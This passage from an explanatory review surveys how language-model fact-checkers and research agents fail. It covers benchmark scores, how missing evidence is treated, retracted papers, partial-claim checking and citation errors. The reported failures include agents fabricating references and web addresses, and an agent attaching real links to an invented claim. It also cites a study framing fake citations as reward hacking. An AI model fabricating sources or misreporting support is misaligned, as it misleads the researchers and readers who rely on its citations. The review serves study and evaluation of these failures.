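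In every group but ConnectomeDB, the team removed claims that a small model answered correctly five times out of five without searching. This makes the test harder than a random sample from these databases. Some refuted claims are also harder to check than others. More than half of those from SIGNOR are confirmed effects with "activates" and "inhibits" swapped, so papers directly contradict them. But for a pair of molecules that ConnectomeDB's curators rejected, there may be no paper that denies the connection. The labels can also be out of date if the curators haven't caught up with new results.

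All the agents used Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off and had the same paper-search tools. Besides ProClaim and PaperQA2, they included the coding agents Claude Code and Codex; FIRE, a fact-checker designed for web searches; and OpenScholar, which answers questions from scientific papers. These scores come from one model in one setting, and agents using newer models with reasoning on may do considerably better.

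A system that abstains gets no credit for that claim, so a low score can mean many wrong verdicts or few verdicts of any kind. The two are easy to separate:

accuracy when committing = agreement / (1 − abstention rate)

On SIGNOR, OpenScholar agreed with the label on 36% of the claims and abstained on 58%, so it was right about 86% of the time when it gave a verdict (36/42). Each cell below gives agreement, abstention and accuracy when the system gave a verdict, in percent.

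| System | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | NASA | NUBASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProClaim | 80, 12, 91 | 78, 5, 82 | 72, 14, 84 | 66, 14, 77 | 52, 36, 81 |
| Claude Code | 83, 4, 86 | 74, 5, 78 | 82, 10, 91 | 55, 33, 82 | 22, 65, 63 |
| Codex | 86, 4, 90 | 74, 3, 76 | 79, 10, 88 | 57, 28, 79 | 19, 59, 46 |
| PaperQA2 | 71, 11, 80 | 70, 8, 76 | 79, 13, 91 | 69, 17, 83 | 19, 33, 28 |
| FIRE | 75, 6, 80 | 50, 14, 58 | 73, 9, 80 | 70, 7, 75 | 8, 12, 9 |
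| OpenScholar | 36, 58, 86 | 50, 32, 74 | 22, 73, 81 | 3, 96, 75 | 2, 98, 100 |

The third number can be misleading, because a cautious system may commit only on easy claims. OpenScholar's 100% on NUBASE is based on only two claims. But the number still helps distinguish OpenScholar, which mostly declined to answer, from FIRE, which gave verdicts on most of the NUBASE claims and got nearly all of those verdicts wrong. FIRE's 8% on NUBASE rises only to 9% by this measure.

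Over all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with 73% of the labels, against 68% for both Claude Code and Codex. The difference is statistically significant, as Ai and colleagues report, but most of it comes from one database, NUBASE. ProClaim got 34 more claims right than Claude Code, and about 25 of them were in NUBASE. Without that database, ProClaim would score about 75% and the other two about 74%. ProClaim also read more text per claim, 0.6 to 1.2 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with 0.1 to 0.6 million for Claude Code.

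Even ProClaim did poorly on the nuclear claims when judged against a program that always answers "supported". Such a program would be right 91% of the time, since 77 of the 85 claims are true.

### When missing evidence becomes a refutation

FIRE's nuclear results show how an empty search can lead to a wrong verdict. Its published scores imply that it marked only 2 of the 77 real states as supported and at least 65 as refuted. Since it can't have found papers disproving 65 real states, it most likely found nothing useful and rejected the claims for that reason. Claude Code and Codex also struggled to find evidence, but they abstained on more than half of the claims.

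Nuclear physics is a hard subject for this kind of search. When the team entered whole claims into Semantic Scholar, such as a sentence naming a nucleus and giving the half-life of its excited state, 83 of the 85 claims returned no papers.

The same error appears in biology. Ai and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on the 406 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB. When given a single abstract that experts had chosen as the reference for the claim, it agreed with 60.3% of the labels. When given five abstracts from an automatic search instead, it agreed with 52.2%, slightly less than the 54.7% that always answering "supported" would score. In both settings, the model refuted too many claims because it found no explicit support in the little it had read.

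The instructions are partly to blame. Under ProClaim-eval's burden-of-proof rule, a claim can be labeled "refuted" merely because a thorough search found no support for it. This rule is defensible and suits a curator deciding whether to keep a database entry. But the model that saw only five abstracts was given the same definition, and its instructions did not specify how much searching counts as thorough.

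Instructions don't fully determine the outcome either. The team told OpenScholar to prefer "refute" over "uncertain" if no passage mentioned the subject of the claim, but it still abstained more than any other system. The question it received with each claim ended with a conflicting instruction to answer "uncertain" if the literature neither supported nor refuted the claim.

How much an empty search should count depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and *d* the probability that the search finds support if the claim is true. If the search never finds support for a false claim, then

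P(true | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a search finds support for 90% of true claims, an empty result lowers the claim's probability of being true from 50% to 9%, which is good grounds for doubt. If the search finds support for only 10% of true claims, the probability falls to 47%, and the checker has learned almost nothing. The full-sentence search for nuclear claims found support for an even smaller share of true claims.

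*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule, under which absence from a source justifies a "no" only if the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete list of the conference's papers can establish that none does, but the first 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete list of main-track papers if the conference had other tracks. In tests, models from three families often answered "no" from partial lists, especially when they had to infer that a list was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced these errors with the opposite one, answering "unknown" despite having a complete list.

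By this rule, an agent could reasonably refute a claim about a nuclear state if the state were missing from a current table that aims to list every known one, but not just because a Semantic Scholar search returned nothing.

Other teams have written the distinction between refuted claims and claims with insufficient evidence into their prompts. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks model-written encyclopedia articles, instructs its checker to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the checker must mark it "insufficient". The project reports that without this rule, a checker overcounts false claims. By contrast, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) merges "refuted" and "not enough info" into one label, "unsupported", on the grounds that the distinction is highly subjective. That label is adequate for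 deciding whether to trust a sentence, but an author can't learn from it whether someone has disproved the claim or nobody has tested it.

Agents also make the reverse mistake of abstaining when they have enough evidence. In the small collections used by *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 34 claims that should have received a definite verdict ended as "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and the program's safety rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. One claim denied that Labor Day can honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a sentence that contradicted this and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

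The most useful thing an agent can add to a verdict of "refuted" is the passage that contradicts the claim. If the agent can't produce one, it should report "no support found" and list the sources and queries it used.

### Retracted papers

A search can also return a retracted paper. In April 2026, Thelwall tested whether models recognize such papers from memory (*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, 2026). He chose 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All were retracted before October 2023, so the models' training data could have included the retractions. He gave three open models, which had no internet access, the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

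| Model | Retractions recognized, of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

For 125 of the articles, no model identified the retraction. Models would probably miss a larger share of retractions among less prominent papers. When a model identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice referred to the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

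The models seldom made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that had not happened. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, they did so 55 times from full texts and 28 times from titles and abstracts, though they gave no usable answer in nearly half of the full-text cases. The false reports probably didn't come from spotting real flaws, since the same models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the articles.

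Many of the wrong answers about retracted papers included the explanation that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if a retraction would have to appear there. Three articles in the larger set did have "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and eight of nine answers based on the full text identified them as retracted.

Thelwall points out that the online versions of these models can look for the retraction notice, but he did not test how often they do, or how often they find it. An agent with internet access can still miss the notice, because a search may return an archived copy from before the retraction and the agent may then stop searching.

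ProClaim-eval includes some of ConnectomeDB's rejected claims because the papers behind them were retracted. An agent that reads such a paper without learning that it was retracted will tend to answer "supported". The ten measures that ProClaim's judge uses don't include retraction status. A program could check this more reliably than a model by looking up each paper's identifier in a database of retractions before the agent extracts any facts.

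## Accepting claims that the evidence does not support

A checker can find the right paper, read the right table and still accept a faulty claim. This often happens when it confirms the part of the claim that stands out but doesn't check the rest. The mistake is hard to notice afterwards because the passage it cites is real and supports part of the claim.

### How a checker misses the false part

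As an invented example, an agent might check the claim "Trained on the same data, method A makes a third fewer errors than method B" against a paper that has this table.

| Method | Error rate | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2 million |
| B | 6% | 1 million |

The claim is false because A had twice as much training data, and it fails under both the closed-world and the open-world rule. A checker that looks up only the error rates, the obvious figures to check, answers "supported" because 4% is a third less than 6%.

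Liu and colleagues call this shortcut "salient-constraint checking". The checker accepts the whole claim whenever a passage in the evidence implies the claim's most prominent part.

Most test sets can't expose the shortcut because their false claims usually differ from true ones in a single prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend. If the claim had been that A makes half as many errors as B, a checker using the shortcut would have rejected it, and so would a thorough one. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on claims from nine datasets. Most of the explanations did little more than match the claim to a passage. The analysis included only the four-fifths of cases in which the model agreed with the reference label, which may have removed some of the harder claims.

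A checker's design can also encourage it to accept a claim when the evidence supports only the main point. The last step of *CoVer* (2026) rechecks "supported" verdicts by testing whether the evidence validates the claim's "central proposition". It also checks that the evidence concerns the right entity, time and scope, but it could still miss a false secondary detail.

### Building harder false claims

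In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published false claims whose prominent part is true. They started from true claims in three datasets: NLI4CT, which uses reports of breast cancer trials; SciTab, which uses tables from computer science papers; and SciVer, which uses charts from such papers. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote notes on the evidence in three layers:

1. five facts that a reader can take directly from the evidence
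2. three statements that each combine at least two of the facts
3. three conclusions that each combine at least two of the statements

The model then altered one note in the second or third layer, left the facts unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the altered note. One of the researchers reviewed the 685 claims and kept 583.

In one example, a trial admits only Japanese women who have HER2-positive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim matches the trial on disease and tumour size but describes women as eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

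The published examples raise some doubts about the set. GPT-5-mini was told to write claims that no single sentence could refute, yet in one example the line restricting the trial to Japanese women refutes the claim by itself. A model that accepts this claim has overlooked a detail, not failed to combine facts. According to the altered note in the SciTab example, models using a technique called TVmax consistently have the highest accuracy "across all attention settings". The table covers three settings but has TVmax results for only two, and TVmax has the best overall score in both. The note goes beyond the table, but the table doesn't clearly contradict it.

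Liu and colleagues tested eight proprietary models. Each cell below gives the percentages of true claims accepted, ordinary false claims rejected, and harder false claims rejected.

| Model | NLI4CT | SciTab | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2, 94.1, 88.7 | 75.5, 93.0, 91.0 | 55.9, 92.5, 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7, 91.1, 84.7 | 79.0, 92.0, 82.5 | 78.4, 84.5, 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1, 91.1, 76.8 | 84.0, 88.0, 77.0 | 78.9, 87.8, 63.4 |
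| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3, 85.1, 73.4 | 58.5, 81.0, 67.0 | 66.7, 59.2, 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1, 86.6, 73.9 | 87.0, 89.0, 74.0 | 75.6, 87.3, 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2, 91.6, 82.3 | 66.5, 91.5, 83.5 | 65.3, 90.6, 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7, 91.6, 86.2 | 75.0, 92.5, 89.5 | 52.6, 94.8, 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2, 91.1, 84.7 | 65.5, 90.5, 87.5 | 52.6, 91.1, 85.9 |

Every model rejected fewer of the harder claims on every dataset. The largest drop was Gemini 3.0 Flash's on SciVer, from 87.3% to 60.6%, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 92.5% to 87.7%. On NLI4CT, the drops ranged from 5.4 to 14.2 points, although Liu and colleagues give 3.0 to 12.7 in their text, which doesn't match their table. With about 200 claims of each kind, a 5-point difference can easily be chance, so none of GPT-5.4's drops is convincing alone, though its rejection rate fell on all three datasets.

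### Why the harder claims get through

The shortcut would produce drops like these, but other explanations are possible. The harder claims are also longer, but length is probably not the cause, because models rejected about as many ordinary false claims after Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 from each dataset in a longer, more formal style. It is harder to rule out that some of the drop comes from a greater willingness to accept any claim that combines several facts, since models also accepted more true claims of that kind.

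The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. For three models on NLI4CT, an automated judge scored from 0 to 100 how thoroughly the reasoning covered all parts of a claim. The average score was 91 to 92 when the models correctly rejected a harder claim, but 64 to 71 when they wrongly accepted one. These scores are weak evidence, because the judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.47 with a human's. The rubric also deducts points for noticing a gap and accepting the claim anyway, so wrong verdicts would tend to score lower even if the reasoning were equally thorough.

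Liu and colleagues also gave the models the notes behind each claim, which have three layers, starting with the facts. The facts alone did not consistently help, but adding the second layer did. With all three layers, the models scored almost perfectly on NLI4CT and SciTab, but only returned to their original level on SciVer. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have the facts but can't combine them. The improvement from the second layer is decent evidence for this. The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence because the third layer includes the correct conclusion, so the model only has to detect that the claim differs from it.

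Models can also reach a one-sided verdict when the relevant evidence is not hidden in a secondary detail. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models evidence both for and against each of 150 claims, along with a detailed description of the verdict "conflicting" and three examples of its use. The models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims.

### Strictness and discrimination

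A checker can accept fewer false claims by becoming stricter or by getting better at telling true claims from false ones, which is called discrimination. Suppose a checker scores how well the evidence supports each claim and accepts claims that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. The horizontal axis is the share of false claims accepted, the vertical axis is the share of true claims accepted, and each threshold gives one point. Guessing produces a diagonal line, while a perfect checker reaches the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves a checker along its curve, and better discrimination lifts the whole curve. A standard formula for the curve, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies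 to models' refusals of unsafe requests, is

*H* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*F*) + *d*′)

Here *H* is the share of true claims accepted, *F* is the share of false claims accepted, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *d*′ measures how well the checker distinguishes true claims from false ones. At *d*′ = 0 the checker is guessing. At *d*′ = 1.7, a checker that accepts 26% of false claims accepts about 85% of true ones. A stricter checker with the same *d*′ that accepts only 10% of false claims accepts about 66% of true ones.

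Liu and colleagues argue that prompts change how strict a model is without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts: a plain one, one with the open-world rule, one with the closed-world rule, and a version of each rule that told the model to split the claim first. The results formed a smooth curve from lenient to strict, with the plain prompt in the middle. Stricter prompts caught more of the harder false claims but also rejected more true claims. Even with the strictest prompt, the model did worse on the harder claims than on the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plain prompt fell on the same curve, from which Liu and colleagues infer that model families differ in strictness rather than in reasoning ability.

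Their main results let us check that inference. Solving the formula for *d*′ gives *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*), and the next table gives *d*′ calculated from the results on the true claims and the harder false claims.

| Model | *d*′ on NLI4CT | *d*′ on SciTab | *d*′ on SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
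| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The argument fits Gemini 3.0 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 well. Sonnet's rejection rate for the harder false claims on SciVer was 22 percentage points higher, but it also rejected far more true claims, and the two models distinguish true claims from false ones almost equally well. The argument doesn't hold for models in general. On all three datasets, GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer true claims than GPT-5-mini and more of the harder false ones, and a change of threshold can't produce both differences. GPT-5.4 also did better than Sonnet 4.5 on both kinds of claim in every dataset, though the margins were small enough to be due to chance. A better model can therefore accept fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones, even if a stricter prompt can't.

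The argument about prompts rests on one model and five prompts, but experiments on other tasks are consistent with it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. With a plain explanation, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. Their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the harm. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Papers usually explain their results persuasively, so a checker that reads the explanation along with the data may also become more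 lenient.

Larger models can also be stricter without being more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same evidence for 300 general claims. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 because it abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it gave a verdict.

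### Whether the limit is reasoning

Liu and colleagues call the failure a "reasoning bottleneck" that instructions can't overcome. Results on newer models suggest that how a checker asks the question also contributes.

Bao and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5 judged each SciClaimEval table or figure separately, it labelled both the original and the altered copy correctly in 74.4% of pairs. When it saw both copies and had to pick the one that supports the claim, it was right 97.7% of the time. Picking between two copies is easier because a guess succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. Fable 5 was right about 86% of the time on single images. By the usual signal-detection formula, a checker with that accuracy should pick the right copy about 94% of the time, even if it is no better at telling originals from altered copies when it sees both.

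But the scores of a three-model combination suggest that the models also sometimes noticed a difference between the original claim and its altered copy that their separate verdicts didn't reflect. The best possible threshold raised the combination's share of correct pairs only from 71.9% to 72.4%. Comparing the two scores within each pair fixed another 80 of the 352 pairs. In those pairs, the models had scored the original higher than the altered copy, but both scores fell on the same side of the threshold. When both versions got the same label, that label was "supported" about twice as often as "refuted" (65 pairs against 31). For a published table, a checker could instead write a narrower version of the claim and ask which version fits the evidence better, though Bao and colleagues did not test this.

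A model can hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of open models, and the classifiers told true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including statements with a negation. Several of the models answered poorly on the same statements until they were trained further. Wrong answers alone therefore don't show that a model can't work out the right ones.

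Newer models still accept unsupported claims when they answer quickly. In October 2026, Do Rosario and Atef, in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave GPT-6 Astra 495 general claims with evidence and told it to reject a claim if any important part lacked support. It accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14.1%), and its published scores imply that it also rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones (27%). At a higher reasoning setting, it still accepted 26 unsupported claims. It could probably do better, because the prompt ruled out written reasoning in the answer, and at the lower setting the model also did no hidden reasoning on 407 of the claims. A much cheaper commercial model, Jev, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (73.3% against 73.8%) but accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims.

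### False claims that cite real studies

In *Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026), Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou tested models on 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study. Experts at Health Feedback, a fact-checking site, had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models judged each claim three times, answering "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". A short prompt asked for a verdict, while a detailed one first had the model summarize the study, interpret the claim, and list what supported the claim, what contradicted it and what it distorted.

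Each cell gives the share of claims that a model refuted, supported and left undecided, in percent. The remainder are unusable answers.

| Model | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt | No study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.5, 20.6, 46.8 | 74.6, 15.9, 9.5 | 84.9, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.8, 32.1, 45.6 | 44.6, 38.6, 15.7 | 76.6, 12.7, 9.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7, 30.6, 29.8 | 73.4, 23.8, 2.8 | 82.1, 4.8, 8.3 |

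The detailed prompt raised GPT-5's refutation rate from 32.5% to 74.6%, but most of the increase came from claims it had previously left undecided, and its false support fell by less than 5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 refuted at most 44.6% of the claims with the full study, and 48.0% with only the relevant passages. With the full study, the detailed prompt made Opus 4.7 abstain less, so it refuted more claims but also falsely supported more.

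All three models did best without the study. Their training data may have included fact-checks debunking these claims, or they may tend to reject surprising health claims. The study may also have misled them because its real findings match part of the claim, so checking only the prominent part would miss the error.

The test can't separate these explanations because every claim in it is false. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%, so the results don't show how often a model would reject a true claim. They also don't show whether the detailed prompt made GPT-5 better at telling true claims from false ones or only more likely to answer "incorrect". Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require a matching set of claims that the studies do support.

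### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A checker could reject the claim about methods A and B because it misread 4% as 14%. The verdict would be right, but the author would point out the misreading and leave the difference in training data unfixed.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a model identifies the actual mistake when it rejects its own wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini answered graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, then checked its answers. It identified the mistake in only 19 of the 75 wrong science answers it rejected, and in 30 of the 117 in mathematics. GPT-5-mini judged which explanations were right. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current models may do much better.

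Ghafoor and colleagues examined the reasoning behind correct refutations by newer models. They broke the explanations into separate arguments, each naming one way the claim misuses the study. Of GPT-5's 158 arguments, 19% matched the expert's, and most of the others were valid. About 18% failed, because the study didn't support them or they weren't enough to justify the verdict. The failure rate was 20% for Qwen3-32B and 13% for Opus 4.7. These rates are approximate, since the same three models judged whether the arguments were sufficient, and a single researcher, who knew which model had written each argument, checked them against the studies.

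Consistency is also a poor guide to correctness. With the full study and the detailed prompt, Opus 4.7's verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs, although it refuted fewer than half of the claims. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.1, so the model was likely to repeat its answers whether or not they were right.

Several models can also agree that a false claim is true. In *JuryProbe* (2026), three models judged 190 false SciFact claims without seeing any sources. They accepted 40 by majority vote, including 10 unanimously. A second panel accepted 44, including 21 unanimously. Checking the accepted claims against the sources reduced the number of false claims accepted to 3 for the first panel and 2 for the second.

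## Citing sources that do not support the statement

Agents cite sources for most of what they write, including their verdicts on other people's claims. Apart from retracted sources and numbers taken from the wrong experiment, these citations fail in three ways.

A cited source may not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references are to works that do not exist.

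A cited source may exist but be about something else. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the index number of an orthodontics paper.

A source may also cover the right subject without supporting the statement as worded. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series "a finite sum of terms" and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum.

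### Sources that do not exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often models with web search cite web addresses that never existed. A program tried each address and, if the address didn't work, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If it found no copy, it counted the address as fabricated.

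Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses that ten models cited when answering 100 research questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of fabricated addresses, at 3.0% of 641. The deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest, at 13.3% of 11,309. OpenAI's deep-research agent fabricated only 3.5% of 4,121. Including addresses of pages that had once existed, 5% to 18% did not work. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but its counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The larger figure may cover all 23 models in the dataset Rao and colleagues used.

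It is doubtful that the reported fabrication rates are lower bounds, as claimed. A real page that has gone offline counts as fabricated if the archive never saved it, which raises the rate.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool that tests links, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

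Models without web search do much worse. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. A program searched four indexes for each title, and people reviewed the possible matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabrications. The test may make models look worse than they are. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication, so there may be no real paper that fits.

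Asking a model whether a reference exists is a poor check. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with online search on 100 references, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56%, but only by rejecting nearly all the references, including 88% of the valid ones.

Programs that look up references can also make mistakes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one its indexes don't cover. The measured rate of fabrication also depends on how researchers define it. That study counts a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title cited with another paper's authors as fabricated.

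Human reviewers also miss fabrications. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

### Real sources that do not support the statement

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. The study checked whether each cited link worked and whether the page was relevant and supported the statement. An unnamed model judged relevance and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements on support.

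Subtracting each score from the previous one gives the percentage of citations that first failed at that test. This assumes that dead links also failed the relevance test and that irrelevant pages also failed the support test.

| Model | Dead link | Unrelated page | Relevant page, no support | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 33.5 | 58.8 |
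| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 29.7 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7 | 11.9 | 48.5 | 38.9 |

For every model in the table, the most common failure is citing a relevant page that doesn't support the statement. This is also the failure readers are least likely to notice, since the link works and the page looks relevant.

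The exact percentages are less reliable. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but the share of questions that each model answered with valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the table is probably based on 30 questions per model. The largest number of cited statements they mention is 1,272, for GPT-5 Mini.

Their method also makes citations look worse in three ways. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. And the judge compared each statement with one source at a time, so it could find that neither source supported a sentence that combines facts from both.

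These effects may also explain part of the drop in support that Onweller and colleagues found in longer searches. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. They attribute the drop to information overload, but an agent that reads more pages probably also combines more sources in each sentence, which this method penalizes. They give no citation counts for these runs, and an agent limited to two tool calls can't cite many pages.

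Many citations that don't fully support a claim still support part of it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models backed clinical claims with exact quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims. Most of the rest had partial support, and quotations that gave no support were rare. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the support and agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

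An agent can also cite a real paper that closely resembles the right one. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 replaced one paper with another by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease.

Catching a citation that does not support its statement often requires reading the cited paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 45 citation errors in astrophysics papers, such as a changed number or a dropped condition. A system that retrieves and reads the cited papers found 21 of them, and no other system found more than 12. The others included single models, which had no tools and relied on memory.

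### Why a search can return the wrong paper

Many search tools turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that this similarity measures shared subject matter. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" favours papers that mention X and Y, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else.

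Word matching has the same weakness, and it is easier to calculate. One measure divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of different words in both. Take these invented sentences, treating "reduce" and "reduces" as one word:

- "Treatment X did not reduce symptom Y" shares 5 of 7 words with the claim, a score of 0.71.
- "Patients given X reported milder Y" shares 2 of 9, a score of 0.22.

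The sentence that refutes the claim ranks far above the one that supports it. Embeddings handle paraphrases such as "milder" better, but a high similarity score doesn't show whether a source supports or refutes the claim. A search can therefore find candidate sources, but a separate reading step is needed to determine whether they support the statement.

### Tracing an error to the agent that introduced it

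Deep-research systems often divide the work among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, researcher agents turn search results into notes, and an agent called the orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Each can lose a citation or change a fact. In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a way to locate these errors by comparing each agent's sentences with what that agent had received. They sort the errors into four types:

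- Hallucination: the material the agent received does not fully support the sentence.
- Reliance on uncited input: the support comes from a note that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the agent drops the citation. A sentence about Berkshire Hathaway keeping its major holdings lost its link to the company's 1992 shareholder letter.
- Insufficient citations: the agent leaves out a source it needed. One sentence put a $1 billion investment by PwC at about 0.5% of annual fee income, but the press release it cited gave only the investment.

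They tested three systems on 20 research questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Among sentences that need a citation, "Supported" in the next table is the share that their sources support.

| System | Orchestrator's model | Supported | Errors traced to orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
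| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent's low score is partly a formatting problem, because its reports sometimes cite internal notes that a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to real sources.

The 84.7% for AI-Q shows where the last error happened, not necessarily the first. The tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. This is partly why most errors are attributed to the orchestrator, even though Hirsch and colleagues found errors in 70.8% of the researcher agents' sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's when they sampled each agent separately.

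Some errors pass through the orchestrator undetected. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into shared databases. A researcher agent repeated the claim in its note and attached the addresses of real articles. The orchestrator summarized the note accurately and kept the citations, so the report cited real articles for an invented claim.

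Agents made the fewest errors when they summarized one document at a time. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for the AI-Q search tool's summaries of several pages.

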